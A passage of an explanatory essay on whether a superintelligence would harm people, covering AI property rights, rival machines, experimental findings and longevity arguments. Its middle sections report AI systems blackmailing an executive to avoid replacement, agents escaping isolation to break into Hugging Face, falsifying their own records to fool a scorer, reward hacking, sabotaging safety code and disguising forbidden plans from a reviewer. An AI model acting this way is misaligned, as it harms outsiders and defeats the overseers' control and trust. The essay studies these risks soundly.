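This proposal's strength is that it doesn't depend on the machine caring about us. If robots need property law to deal with each other, they may avoid robbing people because that would weaken it. But a law can protect its makers without protecting everyone, as property law protects farmers but not their cows. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them when settlers wanted the land. A commenter on Hanson's post objected that markets had been fair only where something stopped the most powerful from cheating,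 and that nothing would stop a single dominant machine.

Salib and Goldstein tried to show how law could change the incentives before any machine became that dominant. Today an AI system is its owner's property. The owner can switch it off or take anything it earns, so a system with different goals has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike first. They gave the situation these invented payoffs:

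| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People hold back** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to fight wouldn't solve it, because if either side broke the contract and won, there might be no court left to sue in.

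Salib and Goldstein proposed letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then exchange a new vaccine for some computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each side, which is more than a successful attack would be. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so people could deter it with fines. But Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves, since this could suddenly change the balance of power.

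They pointed to evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. In these cases, though, neither side was vastly more intelligent than the other.

Small changes to the game's assumptions can also overturn its result. Salib and Goldstein left out discounting, and said that including it would generally mean more trades were necessary, but it can make any number insufficient. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before because it comes later, the total can never exceed 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 the winner holds after an attack. The model also ends after an attack, whereas a real machine that had seized everything could go on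 producing. It would therefore compare the value of trading with people to the value of everything it could do with their land and energy. Even when trade yields the most, attacking remains the best reply to an opponent who is about to attack, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledged.

Their proposal therefore makes most sense for systems that might lose a war and still need human workers. It could matter a great deal while both conditions hold, but a superintelligence that was sure of winning and had no use for our labour would have neither of these reasons to keep the peace.

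### Several superintelligences

People in this debate often assume that a single machine would control everything. Hanson's proposal works better with several machines, because they would need rules for dealing with each other. But Christiano thought that if AI systems took over, conflict between them would be the most likely reason for humanity to die.

Suppose two machines of equal size both double every month and will eventually divide the available resources in proportion to their size. If one waits a month to keep the Earth livable, it will be half the size of the other, and its share will fall from a half to a third. Alone, it would have lost almost nothing by waiting. With a rival, it loses a third of what it would otherwise have had, and a machine with only a trace of kindness won't give up that much to spare people. A comment on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being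 "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) made a similar point by asking how many of your own children would have to face starvation before you killed a dog for meat.

The two machines could avoid this by agreeing to wait. But a commenter on Soares's post observed that they could also agree to divide everything between themselves, with humans excluded from the negotiations. Another pointed out that constant fighting among the colonial powers did not save the people they colonised.

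While superintelligent machines are still racing each other, rivalry mostly hurts people, because any machine that makes room for them falls behind. Rivalry becomes more useful to people once the race is over. If several machines respect each other's property, only one needs to care about us, because it can provide our sunlight from its own share. If ten machines each had an independent 10 per cent chance of caring, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. But the chances probably wouldn't be independent, since companies train their systems on similar text in similar ways, and one spiteful machine could use its share to harm us.

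### When slight regard is enough

Even a weak preference for keeping people alive would be enough for a secure superintelligence without serious rivals to spare them. It would leave a gap in its solar collectors so that sunlight reaches Earth, accept a month's delay and devote resources to policing. It would kill everyone, by blocking their sunlight or using them as fuel, only if it were almost perfectly indifferent to them or malevolent. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is that indifferent because he gave it only one goal. A system with hundreds of preferences, many of them learned from people, might well not be.

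An AI could also kill people while being much less indifferent to them. A machine fighting a war for its survival might kill civilians because it cared more about winning than about them, as most human armies have. Christiano added that a fairly weak AI system might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill them because it had no safer way to stop them resisting. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. Another participant in the discussion first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered this to about 20 per cent. These are guesses by people who take the danger seriously but don't think extinction is certain.

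Even if the machine cared slightly about people or was secure in its position, people would not regain control of their future. Soares allowed that humanity might survive on a spare asteroid or in a zoo run by aliens, but he cared much more about losing the rest of the universe. By Carlsmith's definition, too, the catastrophe could already have happened with everyone still alive. People would keep their one part in 2.2 billion of the sunlight only as long as the machine let them, and they would have no way to get it back if the machine took it.

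## What trained systems have shown so far

Whether a superintelligence would leave people the sunlight they need depends on what it learned to care about in training. Nobody has a superintelligence to study, but researchers have run many experiments on weaker systems, and in July 2026 some of those systems caused a serious incident. The results mostly bear on the sixth premise of the case for harm, which is that developers' methods do not reliably prevent harm. They also show which kinds of hostility training can produce.

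### Models that talk like villains

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had unintentionally trained a model to behave in ways that looked malevolent. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The new model wrote insecure code, as expected, but when asked open questions on other subjects, it also sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans or gave malicious advice. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a few questions the researchers had selected, and about 6 per cent of the time on a wider set they had fixed in advance. The original model almost never did. *Nature* later published a version of the work.

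The control experiments are the most informative part. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, describes them as showing no such effect from training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So the flawed code alone didn't cause the effect, which apparently depended on what the code implied about whoever was supplying it. A contractor who slips a faulty program to a client is probably dishonest in other ways too, but a teacher who writes the same program for a security class gives no sign of dishonesty.

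*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reported the same effect with other kinds of bad answers. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, with 6,000 questions on each. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

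The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a model by giving high scores to wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written example, so they suggested that the model already contained something like a general villainous character, which training only had to bring out. They looked for it with a tool that splits a model's internal activity into millions of patterns, and found one that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

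This somewhat resembles the goal slot that defenders of the argument about schemers imagine, since changing one thing inside the model redirected its behaviour on many subjects. But a persona is closer to a character than to a goal, and an actor can play Iago without wanting anyone dead. Answers to a few dozen questions don't show whether a model changed in this way would work towards hurting people if it had the means.

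The misalignment was also surprisingly easy to repair. After about 200 examples of good behaviour, Wang and colleagues could no longer detect it in the model trained on insecure code. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem instead of removing it, so the bad behaviour returns when something in the context triggers it. A test without the trigger would then be falsely reassuring.

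The researchers trained all these models on deliberately bad answers, which no company would do to a product. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, could do similar damage by accident. Anthropic's researchers studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with rewards on tasks they had selected from Anthropic's own training because the cheats worked on them.

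In one experiment, a model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but it continued to misbehave when carrying out tasks.

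The most effective remedy was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated nearly every time, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Similarly, somebody who bluffs at poker doesn't usually become a liar at home, because bluffing is allowed in poker. The result fits the control experiment with educational code and suggests that the model learns partly from what its behaviour implies about its character.

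Cheating doesn't always spread this far. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had hacked rewards on real programming tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad ill will. Given both results, malevolence is a possible by-product of careless training, and more likely than a count of possible goals would suggest. The results don't show that it is the usual outcome, since the same methods produce a well-behaved model when the answers are good and the scoring is sound.

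### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic also tested whether models would harm people to achieve some other goal. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's researchers put 16 leading models from several companies into simulated workplaces, where the models could read company emails and act without asking anyone. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96 per cent of runs. In other scenarios models leaked confidential documents, and in the most extreme one many took an action that would have led to a man's death.

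This is the same kind of hostility as HAL 9000's, since the model would have no reason to threaten the executive if he cancelled the replacement. The tests support part of the argument from instrumental convergence, because models from different companies acted to stay in operation.

The obvious objection is that the researchers, by their own account, forced the models to choose between failure and harm (Fortune, 2025). They expected real workplaces to offer many alternatives; a model might, for example, ask the executive to reconsider. The scenario also put the threat and the means of blackmail in the same small set of emails, as a thriller would, and a model trained on thrillers may have continued the story in the usual way.

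The 96 per cent figure is therefore useless as an estimate of how often a model would blackmail someone at work, but it is good evidence that safety training hadn't ruled out blackmail. If we forced an employee to choose between losing his job and threatening his boss, we would learn little about how he ordinarily behaves, but we might still be surprised if he chose the threat nearly every time.

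### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident happened while OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could attack software, and nobody had designed it as a dilemma. The test used a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a secret string known as a flag. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, so many of the tasks were impossible.

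OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. Some agents with impossible tasks got round these restrictions and began leaving messages for others. About 1,200 agents eventually used the same message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in which they took control of servers and obtained some private data. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

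The agents wanted to pass the test. Many already had their flags, because they had worked out how to produce them without doing the task. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way, so they hoped to find something at Hugging Face that would tell them how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

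| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but the main finding is still fairly clear because it matches what the agents wrote to each other. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the agents were wrong about the scorer. The scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so breaking into another company didn't improve their scores.

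One of the Hugging Face employees who investigated the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It resembled a student who breaks into the examiner's house to find the marking scheme but has no wish to hurt the examiner. The attack was plainly not malevolent, judging by what would have stopped the harm, because most of the agents would probably have left Hugging Face alone if someone had told them that their flags were good enough.

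Records that came out in August suggest that the models did consider their work cheating, though Fortune had raised the possibility in July that they did not. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and the others were doing it. More than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

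A few agents held back. One refused to take part. Another had a credential that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and it left them alone, though it continued the break-in. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, a second agent vetoed this as manipulation, and the first dropped the idea. The agents seem to have had a slight regard for outsiders, which affected their actions mainly when it didn't interfere with the project. Christiano's argument that a trace of kindness might save people also assumes that sparing them would require little sacrifice. If these agents are any guide, a trace of kindness is realistic, but it gives little protection to anyone who has something the AI is trying to get.

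The incident is also the best evidence so far about power-seeking outside a staged scenario. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample had a general interest in credentials and infrastructure, and according to OpenAI, some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering whatever might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior. It also predicts that agents will protect themselves, yet many ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help others. Some thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so they weren't giving up much, but one still had a very large budget left when it agreed to run such an experiment.

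This behaviour doesn't fully fit either side of the dispute over whether trained systems want reward. As Cohen would expect, the agents reasoned at length about what produced a passing score and tried to interfere with that process. But an agent that cared only about its own score would not sacrifice a run to improve a stranger's score.

OpenAI blamed the behaviour partly on training. Its staff reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating had become more common as the run went on, and that the reward had then strengthened it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication had also increased, which OpenAI thought might have started with legitimate training in teamwork. The agents were also too willing to take orders from each other. One had stopped because it recognised that it shouldn't attack a real company, but when another posted "GO"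 on the board with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as permission.

How much the incident shows about what happens "by default" depends on which precautions count as special. The test ran without several protections that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT set-up and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during these tasks. Its system for monitoring models' reasoning wasn't running on the test either, and OpenAI calculated that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But if a method is safe only with every protection on, it will sometimes fail in an organisation that sometimes leaves them off. Staff had also seen an agent using a message board in late May, but nobody responsible for the later security response understood what that meant.

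The outside investigators looked mainly at one week, and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had no access to the research model. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on an analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had joined the attack. They warned that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so their report may be too charitable.

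### Consistent errors and random ones

A machine that took over the world would have to pursue the wrong goal consistently for a long time. Models often fail in a much less organised way, giving a bad answer on one attempt and a different bad answer, or a good one, on the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind, using a standard formula:

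error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kilograms too high has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. One that reads 3 kilograms too high half the time and 3 too low the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both scales have the same total error. Subtracting 3 from every reading would correct the first, but no fixed adjustment would improve the second. Hägele and colleagues defined incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second.

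Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and a family of open models called Qwen3 on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 attempts at each question. In every setting, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the random share of its errors. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers divided attempts at the same question into longer and shorter ones, the random share of errors was much larger in the longer ones, although both groups were about equally accurate.

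Bigger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their incoherence followed a noisy trend, staying the same or rising with size. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks learned the correct target faster than they learned to move towards it steadily. The researchers concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

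If this held for much more capable systems, it would weaken the fourth and fifth premises, since a machine that can't stick to a plan would have trouble overpowering anyone. But the random share of error can rise even as random and consistent error both fall. Suppose a weak model has a total error of 10, of which 5 is random, and a strong one has a total error of 4, of which 3 is random. Incoherence has risen from 50 to 75 per cent, but the strong model makes less of both kinds of error. It is therefore better at carrying out a plan, and its ability to take over depends on how well it does that, not on which kind of error limits it.

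Hägele and colleagues pointed out a more important limit, which is that their tasks had clear right answers, so the training objective nearly matched the intended one. They worried that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models became more capable. ExploitGym seems closer to this case. Its agents had been trained in ways that sometimes rewarded cheating, and hundreds of them worked on the same unwanted project for days.

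Groups may also be steadier than their members. Averaging the answers from several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts but leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues thought this would often be impractical for real-world actions, which can't be undone and repeated. Agents that check each other's results could still get some of the same benefit. Wijk and colleagues described agents on the board testing and correcting each other's theories, and thought the group had achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. But the agents also overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to wait and sometimes acted on confident guesses that turned out to be wrong.

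### Training the faults away

Developers can often reduce a fault once they have noticed it and can measure it, and AI systems can now do much of that work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to run teams of five automated researchers. Each team worked on one of ten faults, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking. An automated researcher read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and used the result to choose what to try next. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any of the test questions in training.

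To score a method, Chen and colleagues used three to five tests of the same fault, and calculated for each test

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method's score on each test was the fraction of the possible improvement that it achieved. If a model tells the truth 60 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the score is one half. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which multiplies them together and then takes a root, so a zero on one test made the overall score zero.

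The winning methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved behaviour on a further test that the automated researchers had no information about, in nearly all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the automated researchers trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This matters for the counting argument because, for these faults, training against three to five varied tests was enough to teach something more general than a fix for each case.

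Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, also submitted ideas for seven of the faults. The automated researchers' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unequal. People had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw how it performed. The automated researchers' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

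In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit covering all ten faults. The released version, which had the full training, scored 72 per cent. On the faults the audit measured, the less capable model's training data worked nearly as well as Anthropic's full training.

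Monitoring caught automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4 per cent. In most cases they resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method, and Chen and colleagues thought that the automated researchers weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

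People already knew how to measure all the faults in this study, and it did not test whether the methods would hold up after long further training on other tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, considered what might happen when automated researchers move on to problems with no agreed test. Even if none of the systems is scheming, their work could look convincing while containing serious mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then release a misaligned successor, believing they had made it safe. This is worse than a failure they know about, because a company that knows it has failed can still delay the release.

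### When the model notices the test

Any estimate of a model's safety also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Anthropic's blackmail experiments gave some reason to doubt this. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first decide whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of runs where it said it was being tested. The runs may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference. Still, a good result is less reassuring if the model could tell that it was being tested.

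The agents in ExploitGym reasoned almost entirely about being scored. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent falsified small parts of it. They apparently did this to deceive the automatic scorer, and rarely showed any interest in deceiving people. They did not try to disguise their written reasoning, so investigators could identify their aims, and OpenAI now relies on monitoring that reasoning for the same reason. Monitoring works only while models reason in readable words and don't tailor their reasoning to possible readers. Developers could accidentally weaken it by rewarding models for reasoning that merely looks innocent.

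Some of these findings should apply to more capable systems made in the same way. Such a system would still start from human text, so narrow training could still change its behaviour on many other subjects, for better or worse. It could also still harm people to complete an ordinary task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to complete an impossible assignment, not pursuing a bizarre final goal like making paperclips. They were very persistent and had too little concern for anyone in the way, and greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily change any of this.

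The corrections are harder to extrapolate. Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, OpenAI shut down the runs, and engineers then began to change the training. Each step required people to find out what had happened and to have more control over the machines than the machines had over them. If a superintelligence behaved the same way, people might have neither that knowledge nor that control. The measured rates also can't be used to estimate whether a superintelligence's rates would be higher or lower, because they come from particular models in particular tests, and developers have since trained against many of the faults those tests revealed.

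On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. Such a warning requires a system capable enough to do real damage but not capable enough to hide it or stop people from switching it off. Nobody knows how wide that range is or how long developers will take to pass through it.

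## Friendly superintelligence, unending life and the risk they would justify

Many people who accept that a superintelligence might kill everyone still want somebody to build one, because a friendly one might end disease and old age. Early advocates often expected a superintelligence to be enormously beneficial if it was friendly and disastrous if it wasn't. In the paper that introduced the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom also wrote that a superintelligence could give us an indefinite lifespan. Yudkowsky set out to hasten the singularity before he began to warn about it.

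### How people might stop dying

The engineer Eric Drexler described one mechanism in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He treated ageing as damage, with molecules missing or in the wrong places. A cell repair machine, small enough to enter a cell and guided by its own computer, would compare the structures it found with healthy ones and rebuild whatever was broken. Doctors wouldn't need to know why a tissue had aged. Drexler expected AI to do much of the design work, and in the same book he warned that AI and self-copying machines could destroy us.

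In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed moving the human mind out of the body and into a computer. He imagined a robot surgeon that scans a thin layer of a patient's brain and writes a program to imitate it. The patient, who is awake, switches between the tissue and the program until she can't tell the difference. The surgeon then removes that layer and starts on the next. By the end her skull is empty and her mind runs on a computer, which can keep backup copies.

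Kurzweil's route is more gradual. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept his older dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He expected people who look after their health diligently to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2030, meaning that each year of research would add at least a year to the time they have left. Suppose you have 20 years left and each year of research adds a years to your life expectancy. You use up one year and get a back, so your 20 years last

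20 / (1 − a)

That is 40 years if a is 0.5 and 200 if a is 0.9. If a is 1 or more, the number of years is unlimited.

The most detailed recent forecast comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). His argument runs as follows:

1. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. The gene-editing tool CRISPR is an example.
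2. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.
3. This suggests that talent is scarcer than laboratory time.
4. AI could supply the talent and make such discoveries at least ten times as often, so biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

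Amodei thought powerful AI might prevent nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150. People might then reach "escape velocity", living long enough for further advances to keep extending their lives, though he saw "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible". He was very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

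### Doubts about the promise

Doubling the lifespan is hard because curing diseases adds few years to it. After the age of about 30, a person's chance of dying in a given year doubles roughly every eight years. A treatment that halved the risk from every cause at every age would therefore give someone the risk of a person eight years younger, and add only about eight years of life. To add 75 years this way, doctors would have to cut the risk more than 600-fold. In practice, they would have to slow or reverse ageing.

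Amodei pointed out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75. But as he acknowledged, most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially among children. His better evidence is that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. So not all animals are limited to a human lifespan, but this doesn't show how to extend ours.

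Amodei also thought that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. But people catch a virus within months, whereas a trial of a drug meant to keep 50-year-olds alive until 120 could last 70 years. Researchers could avoid the wait if they had a biomarker, such as a blood test, that showed how fast somebody was ageing. He guessed that this might be the most important thing missing. The biomarker would have to be one that a drug can't improve without slowing ageing, or drug developers would run into the medical equivalent of reward hacking.

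The chemist Richard Smalley also objected that the mechanical fingers of Drexler's machines, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to handle single atoms in so small a space and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that enzymes already build molecules without fingers. Enzymes show that molecular machines are possible, but not that anyone could build one that repairs a whole cell.

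As of 2026, nobody has shown in patients that any treatment greatly extends life by slowing ageing. Amodei thought that AI powerful enough to start his 5-to-10-year period might arrive as early as 2026. In an essay he wrote with ChatGPT's help, Shimabukuro (2026) judged that AI was speeding up biology but that clinical evidence did not yet support a doubled lifespan by about 2028 to 2033. Kurzweil's date for escape velocity has not passed, but it leaves very little time to test any treatment in a clinical trial.

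Uploading avoids these biological problems but raises the question of whether the upload would be you, which experiments may never settle. Suppose a surgeon scans your brain without damaging it and runs the scan as a program. The program remembers your childhood and is certain that it is you, but you are still lying on the table, and its survival may not comfort you much when you die. Moravec answered that a person is a pattern, not a particular body, so whoever carries on the pattern is that person. His layer-by-layer operation makes this easier to believe because there are never two of you, although it could end with the same program on the same computer. Somebody who gives uploading a 50 per cent chance of preserving her should count the extra years at half their value.

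Critics have also called the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", because it promises new bodies and an end to death within the believers' own lifetimes. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would reach escape velocity in his early eighties. The resemblance to religion is a good reason to check the dates for wishful thinking, but it doesn't make the forecast false. People prayed for deliverance from smallpox long before there was a vaccine. The forecast of extinction also resembles religious prophecy, so the comparison doesn't favour either side.

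### Making a machine friendly and keeping it that way

A machine that knew enough about human cells to stop them ageing would also know how to kill them, so the promised benefits depend on its goals. A friendly AI would have to keep its good goals as it improved itself.

Häggström's five steps show why a machine with one settled goal would try to keep it. But the machine also has to make sure that its improved versions share the goal, and this is difficult even in theory. Suppose a machine replaces itself only when it can prove that the new version will be safe. The new version is cleverer, so the old one can't predict and check each of its actions, and must instead prove that whatever the new version proves to be safe really is safe. If both versions use the same rules of proof, the old machine has to prove that its own rules are trustworthy. A theorem by the mathematician Martin Löb shows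 that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can do this. The machine could still prove that a successor's rules are trustworthy if they were weaker than its own, but then the rules would get weaker with each generation. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013.

Developers don't demand proofs from trained systems, but accumulating errors are still a problem. If each new version has an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping its predecessor's good goals, the chance that those goals survive 100 versions is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. People can correct mistakes between versions if they notice them and are still in charge. AI systems already help to shape their successors' behaviour. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for Claude Opus 4.8.

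Somebody also has to decide which goals are good. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", which he illustrated with a man who must choose between two boxes. The man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful machine would recognize that he really wants box B. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to similarly work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were. It would act only where those wishes agreed.

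The proposal is meant to keep the programmers from permanently imposing their own opinions. If the ancient Athenians had built a superintelligence to enforce their values, we might still have slavery. But people's improved wishes might have little in common. Someone who thinks death gives life its meaning and someone who wants to live for 1,400 years could both learn a great deal and still disagree. The result might also depend on the order in which the machine corrected our mistakes. And developers could have a perfect description of the goals the machine should have without knowing how to give it those goals.

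Geoffrey Hinton argued in 2025 that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one, so developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts. A machine that cared for us like this might protect us without a complete theory of our good. However, a baby controls its mother only in some respects. It can get her out of bed at night, but it can't decide where the family lives. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton's framing and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Most mothers want their children to grow up and make their own decisions, and a machine would need to want the same for people, or they would stay dependent on it.

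### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom (2026) argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even a high risk of disaster could be worth accepting, because all of us are going to die anyway and about 170,000 people do so every day. He compared building a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette.

His simplest calculation gives the average person another 40 years without superintelligence, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. If superintelligence ended ageing, Bostrom assumed that everybody would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. Even this life would not be unending, since accidents and other causes would kill half of them within about 970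 years. If x is the chance that the machine kills everyone immediately, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

The break-even risk depends mostly on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years instead of ending ageing, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. The risk also falls if each extra year is worth less than the one before. As Bostrom noted, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. With the rate of decline he took from health economics, the break-even risk in the simple gamble is about 93 per cent. For somebody who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40, it would be 50 per cent.

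The calculation also leaves out the possibility that people survive but don't live any longer. Suppose s is the chance of getting 1,400 years, x is the chance of immediate death, and people otherwise get their usual 40. The gamble then increases expected years of life when s is more than x/34. If the risk of death were 50 per cent, a 1.5 per cent chance of the long life would be enough. But s is the chance that the machine is friendly, ageing is curable and you are among those who get the cure, all together.

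The prospect of an even longer life would justify the same risk at lower odds. If uploads with backups lived for a million years, one chance in 50,000 of becoming an upload would justify a 50 per cent risk of dying immediately. Blaise Pascal argued similarly that we should bet on God, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs anything we could lose. Many people distrust both arguments, because such reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice if somebody promised a large enough reward.

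Bostrom's calculation also treats two plans as equally good because they give the same life expectancy. One has a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody and otherwise gives everybody 1,400 years. The other is certain to kill 97 per cent of people, chosen by lot, and gives the rest 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second plan mass murder. The calculation leaves out consent too. Surgeons normally ask the patient before they operate, whereas a company that built a superintelligence would be risking the lives of about eight billion people without asking most of them.

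Bostrom was testing a "person-affecting" view, on which only the interests of people who already exist matter. He did not present the result as his overall verdict. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned that judging the best timing, all things considered, would require weighing other important factors.

### Waiting for a safer launch

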